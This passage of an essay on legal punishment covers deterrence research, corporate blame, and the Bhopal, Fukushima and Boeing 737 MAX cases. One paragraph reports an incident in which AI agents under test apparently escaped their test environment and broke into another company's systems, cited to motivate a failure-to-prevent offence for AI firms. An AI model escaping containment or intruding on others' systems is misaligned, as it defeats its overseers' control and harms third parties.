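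Other researchers have found that people do take the amount of harm into account. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people clearly distinguished larger harms from smaller ones when judging how wrong an act was, but the amount mattered much less for acts they considered impure. Geiser (2022) ran four experiments with 2,931 participants, who compared pairs of offenders such as a drunk driver who killed three people and another who killed one. People gave the two drivers more similar sentences if they first considered the one who killed three. They were also more likely to choose equal punishments when asked who deserved less than when asked who deserved more.

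No survey can settle what the drivers deserve, because most people could be wrong about justice. Lewis similarly says that satisfying an angry public may be prudent without being just. But the experiments weaken arguments that treat feelings as evidence. If the order of two questions can change the sentence people choose, our feelings are a poor measure of how much worse it is to kill three people than one, and probably a worse guide to 10,000 deaths.

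Public opinion could still be a reason to punish harm even if harm doesn't affect desert. In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) examine "empirical desert", a theory that Paul Robinson and others have built on studies of what ordinary people think offenders deserve. Carlsmith and colleagues, who include Robinson, suggest that legislators should care about these opinions because people are more likely to obey laws they consider fair. This argument from consequences could justify a longer sentence for the driver who killed the child even if Alexander and Ferzan are right about what he deserves. It also counts against asking jurors to multiply fines for crimes that are hard to detect. Schkade and colleagues suggest that governments that want such fines could have regulatory agencies set them instead.

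## Whether heavier penalties deter people and firms

Becker proposed that a heavier fine can make up for a lower chance of conviction. This works only if offenders respond about equally to both, and most of the evidence on ordinary crime suggests that they don't.

### Arrests and sentences

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews several decades of mostly American research. He gives little weight to early studies that compared crime rates and sentences across states, because a state may have adopted long sentences in response to high crime. Many studies also confused deterrence with incapacitation. When prisons fill up, crime may fall simply because more offenders are locked up.

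Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Four of them tested what happened when some people faced a heavier threat than others.

| Heavier threat | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | People with two such convictions, against people tried for a second but convicted of a different offence | Arrests about 20% lower |
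| Longer federal sentences for felons who used guns in Richmond, Virginia | Adults against juveniles, and Richmond against similar cities | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from the age of 18 in Florida | Offending just before and just after the 18th birthday | A very small fall, not statistically significant |
| Adult courts from the age of majority across the United States | Young men's answers to a survey before and after they reached it | No convincing effect |

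The young men in the last study thought, on average, that the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they came of age, but they did not report committing noticeably fewer crimes. The California law had the largest effect, but Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, who measured it, calculated that imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

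In the fifth study, researchers randomly assigned people who had not paid court fines to different collection methods. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, led many to pay, which the researchers called "the miracle of the cells". Nagin concludes that the threat of a short spell in jail can deter people if it is likely to be carried out, but that adding years to an already long sentence deters few, if any, more people.

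Policing has had larger and more consistent effects. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robberies rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on street policing, changed less. In Washington, D.C., crime around the National Mall fell when terrorism alerts brought in extra police. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places. Seven of nine evaluations of this kind of policing found significant reductions in crime, and few criminals seemed to move to nearby areas.

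Nagin thinks the common summary of this research, that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, is slightly too broad. Nearly all the evidence concerns the chance of arrest, and much less is known about whether convicting or imprisoning a larger share of the people police catch deters crime. He also thinks police deter crime mostly by being visible, and arrest figures don't count the burglar who sees a patrol car and goes home.

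Research on the death penalty does not settle whether the heaviest penalty deters people better than lighter ones. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, quotes the National Academy of Sciences' conclusion that existing studies are uninformative about whether executions raise, lower or have no effect on the number of homicides.

### Why extra years add so little

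Part of the explanation is that people care less about things that are further in the future. Suppose a man minds each year in prison only 80% as much as the year before it. Ten years in prison then seem about as bad to him as 4.5 years would if he minded every year as much as the first, and twenty years seem about as bad as 4.9. Doubling the sentence makes the threat only about 11% worse, whereas doubling his chance of going to prison makes it twice as bad.

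Many people also do not know what the penalties are. Raising the sentence for burglary from six years to nine does not deter a burglar who has never heard of either figure. Most people who commit a crime also expect to get away with it. According to the National Institute of Justice, even very severe punishment deters poorly when criminals think the police are unlikely to catch them.

Nagin adds that arrest itself harms people, apart from any sentence that follows. An accountant arrested for fraud may lose her job and her friends whether she later gets one year in prison or five. These losses may be far greater than the official penalty, and they depend much more on whether she is caught than on the sentence she receives.

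### International courts and mass atrocity

A threat of punishment that prevented one massacre in five would be well worth making, although someone planning a massacre might seem impossible to deter. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Demand for "Beginning" in the Face of the Unprecedented* (2014) quotes Arendt's claim in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* that no punishment had ever had enough deterrent power to prevent crimes. She added that once a particular crime has appeared, it is more likely to appear again than it was to appear in the first place. If Arendt meant that punishment never stops all crime, nobody disagrees with her, but punishment could still prevent some crimes.

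Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, studied 101 countries that had had a civil war since 1945, and counted the civilians whom governments and 264 rebel groups deliberately killed between 1989 and 2011. After controlling for factors such as civil war and the type of government, they estimated that ratifying the court's statute cut killings by government forces by about 47%. They estimated that one more action a year by the court's prosecutors, such as opening an investigation or issuing a warrant, cut these killings by a further 43%.

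Governments choose whether to join the court, and those that join may already be growing less violent. Jo and Simmons got much the same result when they compared members with otherwise similar non-members, though they acknowledge that this cannot rule out unmeasured differences. The figure for prosecutors' actions is the same for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other global changes at the time.

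Jo and Simmons's results for rebels were weaker from the start. Michael Broache, a political scientist, then found duplicated observations in the data, and Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction. In the corrected results, ratification may be associated with *more* killing by rebels, and the apparent effect of prosecutors' actions on rebels is only marginally significant. The error did not affect the results for governments.

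Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, used 5,409 observations from 1989 to 2020, each covering one country in one year. He found about 370 fewer civilian deaths a year in countries where the International Criminal Court had an open investigation, but no significant effect of ratifying the court's treaty. The lack of a ratification effect may be partly because he counted killings by governments and rebels together, if joining the court restrains only one of the two.

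The figure of 370 is probably too high, because prosecutors tend to open investigations after terrible years, and killing often falls after a peak whatever prosecutors do. Dancy left out Rwanda in 1994 because the United Nations created a tribunal for the country straight after the genocide, and including that year would have made the tribunal look enormously effective. His other cases could still have less extreme versions of the same problem.

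Dancy also found that when international courts had passed more and longer prison sentences, fewer civilians died, both in the countries concerned and in the rest of the world. He does not think the sentences deterred anyone, because courts usually pass them years after the fighting and research on ordinary crime suggests that severity matters little. He concludes that they work by teaching people that such acts are wrong. That may be true, but his figures cannot confirm it, because he assumes from the start that the length of a sentence does not deter. In his worldwide analysis, more trials also went with more killing and more sentences with less, and it is hard to see why trials would increase killing if the sentences that follow them reduce it.

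Critics think it is implausible that the court deters crimes. Cronin-Furman (2013), in *Managing expectations*, argues that it catches too few people and punishes them too lightly to deter anyone. *Trials as Messages of Justice* points out that some people who committed crimes in the Yugoslav wars may have sincerely believed they were right and been willing to die for their cause. Others were probably more worried about their commanders than about a distant judge. In the volume introduced by Geneuss and Jeßberger, Drumbl doubts that there is much evidence for deterrence beyond anecdotes, but concedes that it might work on leaders deciding whether to start a war. Jakob Holtermann replies that critics demand more proof than anyone demands of national courts. He compares the court to a slice of Swiss cheese, which has holes but is useful when stacked with other slices.

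Even the anecdotes conflict. Jo and Simmons write that a Congolese rebel group, M23, seems to have committed fewer war crimes after the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga in 2012. Dancy cites research by Broache linking the same conviction to more atrocities and more recruitment of children. Some critics say that the court prolongs wars because leaders who fear prosecution keep fighting. Jo and Simmons find it odd to combine this claim with the claim that nobody fears the court, but both could be true of different people. A general deciding whether to order a massacre may think prosecution unlikely, while a general with a warrant against him has a strong reason to stay in power.

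The court has probably restrained some governments, though nobody can say by how much. Jo and Simmons's data end in 2011, before the court had sentenced anyone, so the length of its sentences can hardly explain their results. Jo and Simmons distinguish *prosecutorial* deterrence, which comes from fear of trial and punishment, from *social* deterrence, which comes from other people's reactions. Ratification was associated with a larger reduction in killing in countries that received more foreign aid or had a growing number of human rights organisations. A government that depends on donors can lose substantial aid even if nobody goes to prison. Arendt may have been right that no punishment fits genocide, but the threat of an inadequate one can still deter some killing.

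### Fines, inspections and advice

Research gives only modest support to the idea that fines deter companies, although heavy penalties would be expected to deter companies more than burglars. A company usually has to pay its fine all at once, so a fine twice as large is twice as bad, up to the limit of what the company can pay. Companies also have lawyers who can find out the maximum penalty.

In the meta-analysis *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) combined the results of many studies of laws, punishments, inspections and other official measures against offences from price-fixing to pollution. They had enough data to calculate an average effect for 19 combinations of measure and study type. Most of these effects pointed towards less crime but were not statistically significant, and a few pointed towards more. Punishments tended to deter, but the effect was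 seldom statistically significant. New laws had a modest effect, but only in studies that compared companies or places at a single time.

Studies without proper comparisons found stronger effects than experiments did, and older studies found stronger effects than newer ones. Governments keep no reliable count of corporate crimes, so many researchers have to use violations that officials happened to find, or ask managers what they would do in an imaginary case. Counting detected violations can make a good policy look bad, because an agency that doubles its inspections will probably find more violations in the first year even if companies are behaving better.

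Two years later, the same four researchers published a second analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), using 80 estimates from 58 studies. Laws and punishments used alone did not significantly reduce offending by companies. Regulatory policy, such as inspections, was the only single measure that did, and not in every type of study. Combining measures had a consistent and significant effect on both companies and individuals. The researchers recommend regular inspections that include some cooperation or education, supported by other measures.

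"Pulling levers" is a strategy that police first used against gangs in Boston. Officers called gang members together and warned them that after a single shooting, police would seek every available penalty against the whole gang, including for unrelated offences such as drug dealing. Nagin reports that some early evaluations of similar programmes found very large effects, while later evaluations found much smaller ones. When an agency inspects, advises, warns and fines the same company, it is also hard to know which of these actions had an effect.

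The favourable result calls for caution. Simpson and colleagues (2014) found that regulatory policy worked consistently only on individuals, whereas Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) found that it worked on companies. The second review offers the stronger evidence for combined measures, but the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, places low confidence in it and high confidence in the first. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, welcomed the second review but noted the limits of the studies behind it. He had a stake in the result, because it supports his own proposal for "responsive regulation", in which officials begin with persuasion and punish if that fails.

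Neither analysis shows that companies would ignore a very large fine. Simpson and colleagues note that offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Becker would also expect companies to offend under those conditions. The studies mostly measure what happens under the penalties governments have imposed, which have rarely come near the value of everything a company owns.

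The apparent value of advice is harder for deterrence theory to explain. Explaining a rule would not stop a company that breaks it because it has calculated that doing so is profitable. If advice helps, some companies must be breaking rules because they have misunderstood them or neglected compliance, and a heavier fine would do little about that.

### Disasters without a track record

Almost all of this research concerns frequent events. Minneapolis had enough calls to the police for researchers to detect a 6% fall. Suppose a country has 100 chemical plants, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident in any year, and a new penalty halves that risk. The chance of a decade with no such accident would be 37% without the penalty and 61% with it. Ten years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence that the penalty had worked, and waiting longer would not help if the disaster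 could happen only once.

The research on certainty also applies to disasters. Punishment for a rare disaster is unlikely because the disaster itself is unlikely, even if the company responsible would be easy to identify. A manager deciding whether to pay for a precaution against a plant explosion has to consider the chance that the plant will explode at all. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 per year, the company would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being penalized for an explosion in a given year, even if prosecutors never failed. The manager therefore faces a severe but very unlikely punishment, which is the kind that deters ordinary criminals least.

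People who run dangerous projects may also underestimate the danger. Suppose an accident would cost a company everything it has, $10 billion. If the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, the company should be willing to spend up to $10 million a year to remove it. If its managers believe the risk is 1 in 100,000, they will spend no more than $100,000 a year. To make up for their mistake, the penalty would have to be $1 trillion, which the company could not pay. No penalty would deter a manager who is certain that there will be no accident.

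Fear of disgrace is limited in the same way, because customers and donors can punish a company or government only for what they know about, and there may be nothing for them to know about before a disaster.

A threat can still have some effect before anyone has carried it out. Dancy reports that in 2002, the year the International Criminal Court opened, the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called 90 of his commanders together to warn them that it might one day prosecute them, although it had never tried anyone. But Dostum's commanders knew what a massacre was and whether they were about to commit one, whereas an engineer who takes a shortcut may not know that it will end in catastrophe. The threat can affect her only if somebody has made her think about that possibility.

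The evidence on police patrols and inspections is therefore more useful here than the evidence on sentences. Inspectors can find a missing safety valve one month and fine the company the next, and such fines can be frequent enough for rival companies to notice. That gives managers a reason to install the valve even if they think an explosion is impossible. But inspections prevent disasters only if inspectors check the right things, and with a new technology, people may not yet know what those are.

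## Punishing a company and its managers

An inspector who finds a missing safety valve usually fines the company, because it may be unclear which employee left it out. A deterrence theorist is satisfied if the company then installs the valve. A retributivist who supports the fine must also believe that a company, as distinct from the people in it, can deserve punishment.

### Whether a company can be to blame

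In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent, with goals and judgments that are not simply those of its members. Part of their case rests on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to start up a chemical plant. Under the company's rules, the plant should start if the valves are sound, the operators are trained and the alarm works. The directors vote on each of these points.

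| | Valves sound? | Operators trained? | Alarm works? | Start the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rules |

Every director thinks the plant is unsafe, but the company starts it. If the directors also took a majority vote on whether to start the plant, the company would hold that all three conditions were met and that the plant should not start, which contradicts its own rules. List and Pettit conclude that a group can stay consistent only if it sometimes reaches judgments that most or all of its members reject.

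They think an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the evidence about that choice, and controls what it does. A company can meet all three conditions. Its board can read safety reports, and the company controls the outcome by arranging for somebody to do the job, no matter who.

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry blamed sloppiness at every level of the company, but the company's trial for manslaughter collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior manager was guilty enough. List and Pettit worry that if we could blame only individuals, people could organise a business so that nobody was fully responsible for the harm it did.

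The philosopher Manuel Velasquez holds that only persons can be blamed, because an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out, and a company does both only through its members. On his view, all the blame in the voting puzzle falls on the directors, since each believed the plant was unsafe and could have refused to go along. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler compared corporate punishment to the deodand, an old English rule under which the Crown confiscated a cart or an animal that had killed someone.

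Velasquez's answer works for the three directors, but it is weaker when the relevant knowledge is spread across departments. If one department knows a valve sticks and another knows the alarm is off, neither may have reason to think the plant is about to explode. The fault then lies in how the company passes on information, and it may be hard to trace to anyone now working there.

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, avoid part of this dispute. They treat culpability in criminal law as insufficient regard for the interests the law protects, and think legal institutions can define it differently from moral blame. On this view, courts can convict a company for defective procedures without deciding whether it has a mind. That is enough for someone who wants to deter or condemn, but a retributivist who thinks punishment has to be morally deserved still needs List and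 Pettit's argument or a similar one.

### The retribution gap

After a disaster, people may want to punish someone even when no person is culpable enough to deserve it. The philosopher John Danaher called this the "retribution gap" in a 2016 article about robots. He argued that people look for an agent to blame for serious harm, and that robots will cause more such harm. But a robot is not a proper subject for retributive blame, and its makers may have been careful and unable to foresee what it would do. Danaher thought this gap might lead people to pick scapegoats or lose trust in the law. The gap might also help those who want to persuade the public to give up retribution.

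Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a related "satisfaction gap", in which victims of harm caused by an AI system are left dissatisfied whatever the courts do. In experiments they describe, people wanted to punish an AI system but doubted that this would work as retribution or deterrence. Punishing the developer may not satisfy victims either. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

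Abbott and Sarch consider punishing AI systems directly and decide that the drawbacks are too great. Ungless and colleagues report that Abbott and Sarch would instead have companies name a "responsible person" who is liable for an AI system's crimes. Someone who accepts that post, along with its salary and its power over the system, has less reason to object to being punished than a scapegoat whom prosecutors choose afterwards. But if she did everything she could to prevent the crime, a court that punished her would be harming her to satisfy the public. Retributivists especially should accept that no one is punished in such a case, because the public's desire for a culprit doesn't show that anyone is guilty.

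### Who pays a company's fine

Shareholders usually bear most of a fine, since the money would otherwise have been theirs. Staff bear some of it if the company cuts jobs or wages. Customers pay some of it if the company can raise its prices, but a company with many competitors usually can't. A company that could have charged more would probably have done so already. An electricity company whose permitted prices depend on its costs may find it easier to pass the fine on to customers.

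Suppose managers hide a defect in 2020, which raises the share price, and a court fines the company in 2026. By then the managers may have retired, and an investor who sold her shares in 2023 keeps her gain. A pension fund that bought in 2025 loses money over something that happened before it owned any shares. To a retributivist, this looks like punishing the innocent, the problem that Coffee called overspill.

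Fining a company differs from imprisoning a burglar, even though both can hurt innocent people, such as shareholders or the burglar's children. Prison would still punish a burglar who had no children, but a fine on a company hurts nobody unless it hurts the people behind it. Shareholders accepted the risk of losing their investment in return for a chance of profit. That is a good reason to make them bear the cost of compensation, but it does not show that they deserve to suffer. A retributivist has least reason to object when a court takes back what the company gained from the crime, because the company's current owners had no right to that money.

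### Liability for managers

Convicting managers punishes people who made the decisions, or could have made better ones. Under the American *responsible corporate officer* doctrine, a court can convict a senior officer of certain offences that she neither committed nor knew about, if she had the power to prevent them.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from two cases about food and drugs. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped mislabelled medicine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had known of earlier problems and said he had left the cleaning to employees he trusted. An officer can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

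Park's fine was $250. Few retributivists would be troubled by that, but the objection grows stronger as the penalty increases. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company had sold eggs that gave thousands of people salmonella. Prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. If a court applied the same doctrine after a disaster that killed 10,000 people, it would face pressure to impose decades in prison on someone who might have been no more careless than Park.

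The British Parliament has created offences of *failure to prevent*. Under a 2023 law, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. Prosecutors do not need to find a guilty senior manager, which was the obstacle in the ferry case. These offences apply to the company, not its managers. Australian workplace manslaughter laws apply to both, with fines in the tens of millions of dollars for employers and up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death.

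*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a failure-to-prevent offence for AI companies. Slabe was responding to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A person who did this would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person, and Slabe thinks no existing offence squarely fits what happened.

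Under his proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Using the system inside the company would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Diamantis has suggested instead that courts treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it, much as they treat an employee's. Slabe objects that this would make the quality of the company's safeguards irrelevant to its guilt, and that courts would still have to find a guilty state of mind somewhere.

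The offence allows a defence of reasonable precautions, which ties punishment more closely to what a company deserves than strict liability would. But the company has to prove the defence, so a court could convict a careful company that kept poor records. It is also unclear what counts as reasonable when nobody yet knows which precautions work. And because the offence requires harm above a threshold, a company could escape prosecution for a near miss, such as an intrusion that engineers happened to stop in time. Slabe expects few convictions and mainly wants companies to take more care. As he describes it, the offence would still leave shareholders to pay the fine.

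### Penalties that discourage companies from looking

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman point out that heavy corporate liability gives a company a reason to prevent crimes by its employees, but also a reason not to look for them, because anything its investigators find may help convict it.

Suppose the authorities discover one in ten crimes without a company's help, and the fine is $100 million. A company that finds such a crime and reports it will pay $100 million, while one that keeps quiet will pay $10 million on average. Doubling the fine adds $100 million to the cost of reporting but only $10 million to the average cost of silence. The company may decide that it is safest not to investigate, because an investigation could produce a memo for prosecutors to find.

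Arlen and Kraakman propose a reduced fine for companies that monitor their employees, report what they find and cooperate, and the full fine for the rest. In the example, a company would do better to report if the reduced fine were a little under $10 million. Even so large a reduction hardly weakens the original threat, because a company that meant to keep quiet was expecting to pay about $10 million anyway. The authorities would also learn of every crime the company found, and could prosecute the employees responsible. In practice the reduction has to be larger still, to cover the cost of looking for crimes.

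A company that commissions a study of how its plant could explode creates the best evidence that its directors knew of the risk. If ignorance protects directors from punishment, they have a reason not to commission such studies. Credit for reporting can help only before a disaster, because reporting an explosion that everyone has seen reveals nothing new. The credit therefore has to go to companies that disclose failed tests and near misses.

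### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, nearly 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The official toll is 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. Survivors' organisations put the deaths above 25,000.

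In 1989 Union Carbide paid the Indian government $470 million to settle all claims. That comes to about $820 for each of the 573,485 victims officials had counted by October 2022. Shareholders and insurers bore the cost of the settlement, while the victims bore most of the losses it didn't cover. In March 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to make the company's owners pay more. Hindustan Times' *Bhopal gas tragedy* reports that the judges left the government to make up any shortfall and called the government's failure to insure the victims "gross negligence".

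In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven former officials of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence. It sentenced them to two years in prison, the maximum for the offence, or a little over three hours for each recorded death. All seven got bail at once. Brijendra Pateriya reports in *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी में हजारों मौत* (2026) that none of them has gone to prison since and that only three are still alive. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, died in the United States in 2014 without standing trial, and Indian courts have listed the company as an absconder since 1992.

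The appeals against the 2010 convictions are still pending. On 18 November 2026 the state's High Court told the appeal court to try to finish hearing them within 30 days, as Amar Ujala's *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी* (2026) reports. Nine days later, two of the men filed new applications, which campaigners regard as another attempt at delay, according to the newspaper Naidunia (2026). Prosecutors have also appealed, asking for heavier sentences.

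The law on dangerous plants changed much sooner. India passed a general environmental protection law in 1986, and in 1991 it required companies handling hazardous substances to insure against accidents. The US Congress responded to the disaster in 1986 by requiring companies to tell local communities about the dangerous chemicals they kept. All these laws passed at least 19 years before anyone was convicted, so the convictions cannot have caused them.

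### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The disaster displaced more than 160,000 people at one point, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. In May 2026 more than 22,600 were still evacuees, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). The meltdown itself killed nobody, but more than 40 hospital patients died after staff had to evacuate them.

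Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant. A panel of ordinary citizens then forced a trial of three former executives for professional negligence, which carried a maximum sentence of five years. According to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*, the main evidence was an internal study which concluded that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant. The waves in 2011 reached about 14 metres. The executives replied that the data were unreliable and that they had trusted the company's safety officials to take suitable measures.

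A Tokyo court acquitted all three in 2019 because it thought they could not have predicted such a tsunami. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 5 March 2025, after one of the men had died. The legal scholar Masahide Maeda, in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), thought the decision was to be expected from earlier Japanese rulings on negligence.

TEPCO's shareholders also sued former executives on the company's behalf. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, about $92 billion. None of them could pay more than a tiny fraction of that. By Shavell's reasoning, a threat to take all of their savings would have made them just as careful.

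On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the order requiring the executives to pay and dismissed all the shareholders' claims, which by then came to 23.4 trillion yen, according to the judgment published by the Courts of Japan. The judges, like those in the criminal case, found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). One of the shareholders told Arab News Japan (2025) that she intended to appeal to the Supreme Court.

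This case is close to Danaher's gap, with a nuclear plant in place of a robot. The company had a written warning that proved roughly right, but no court's finding of personal fault has survived appeal. Whether the judges were right depends on how credible the warning looked before 2011, which the judges of 2022 and 2025 disagreed about.

TEPCO itself has to compensate victims whether or not it was negligent. *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* reports that in September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered it to pay 103 people about 90 million yen in total, or less than 900,000 yen each. Courts have mostly held that the government is not liable, but it has had to provide the money TEPCO needs for compensation. According to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026), Japan's Board of Audit calculated in November 2026 that the state would recover this money in the 2050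 financial year at the earliest, and 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is.

In 2012 Japan set up a more independent nuclear regulator, which imposed stricter safety rules. But paying for one of the worst nuclear accidents in history did not make TEPCO reliably careful. In a business plan on the website of METI (2025), Japan's industry ministry, the company acknowledges a series of security failures and unfinished safety work at another of its nuclear plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

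### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading regulators about a flight-control system linked to the crashes. The department agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and kept certain promises for three years. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to airlines as compensation.

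On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement ended, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025, under a new president, the department offered a deal with no guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the deal required Boeing to pay another fine of $243.6 million, provide $444.5 million for the victims' families and spend $455 million on its own safety and compliance programmes.

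O'Connor thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but believed he had no power to stop it, and he dismissed the charge in November 2025. A federal appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families supported the deal.

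The two fines come to $487.2 million, or about $1.4 million for each person killed. Boeing's revenue in 2018 was about $101 billion, so the fines equaled less than two days' sales. Boeing could have paid far more, so the penalty ceiling does not explain the size of the fines. Prosecutors said they made the last deal because a jury might acquit the company. Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which hurt Boeing much more than the fines did. Common estimates put the direct cost of the grounding at around $20 billion.

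Shareholders bore most of these losses. Some investors sued Boeing, alleging that it had concealed safety problems, but an appeals court has ruled that they cannot proceed as a class on the terms a lower court had approved, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. Prosecutors charged only one individual over the crashes, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot. A jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. He later paid $1 million to settle a civil case over misleading statements to investors. Kremnitzer worried that courts punish followers too much and leaders too little, and the one person charged here seems to have been a follower.

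Before the 737 MAX could fly again, regulators made Boeing redesign the software and required new training for pilots. Congress also tightened the rules for certifying aircraft in 2020. There is less evidence that the agreement with prosecutors made Boeing build planes more carefully, since the panel blew out while the agreement was still in force. In September 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for further safety violations, some connected with that accident.

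## Making investors bear the loss

Boeing's shareholders bore most of the cost of the two 737 MAX crashes, but none of them could lose more than their shares were worth. That limit matters most when a company does more harm than it can pay for. In the 1980s, people made ill by asbestos brought so many claims against the manufacturer Johns-Manville that it went bankrupt. Most of its value, $1.7 billion, went into a trust fund to settle the claims. By 1991 the fund had run out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, as the legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman reported in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. The remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion, and limited liability protected the shareholders from paying any of it.

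The argument for making shareholders pay starts from their influence over which dangerous plants get built and how carefully, since companies need investors' money to build them. Under limited liability, an investor in a dangerous project gets her full share of the profits but can lose no more than her stake, however much damage the project does. She will therefore fund some projects that do more harm than good. If she were liable for the rest of the damage, she would either refuse to invest or demand a larger share of the company in return. A company with dangerous plans would then have to pay more for capital before anyone got hurt.

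### A venture that pays tenfold or causes a disaster

Suppose a venture needs $1 billion. It has a 15% chance of paying its shareholders $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. Otherwise it fails harmlessly. The shareholders lose their money unless it succeeds. For another $100 million, the founders could add a precaution that cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1% and leaves the chance of success unchanged.

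| | Shareholders' average profit under limited liability | Shareholders' average profit if they pay for all the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $500 million | –$500 million |
| With the precaution | $400 million | $300 million |

The shareholders make the most money without the precaution because limited liability caps what they can lose. If they had to pay for the damage, they would make money only if the company took the precaution.

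The same figures show how liability affects the share of the company that investors require. Under limited liability, the company is worth $1.5 billion on average without the precaution, so investors who put up $1 billion break even with two-thirds of the shares. With the precaution they would need 73%, which gives the founders a reason to leave it out. If shareholders had to pay for the damage, investors would refuse to fund the venture without the precaution even if the founders offered them every share, but they would fund it with the precaution for 79% of the shares.

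This argument holds whether or not the investors are to blame. But it depends on how great they think the danger is, since investors, like managers, will not pay for a precaution they think unnecessary.

A retributivist would need to show that an investor was reckless. A venture capitalist who reads the safety reports and presses for an earlier launch might be, but a teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares is unlikely to be.

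### How the loss could reach shareholders

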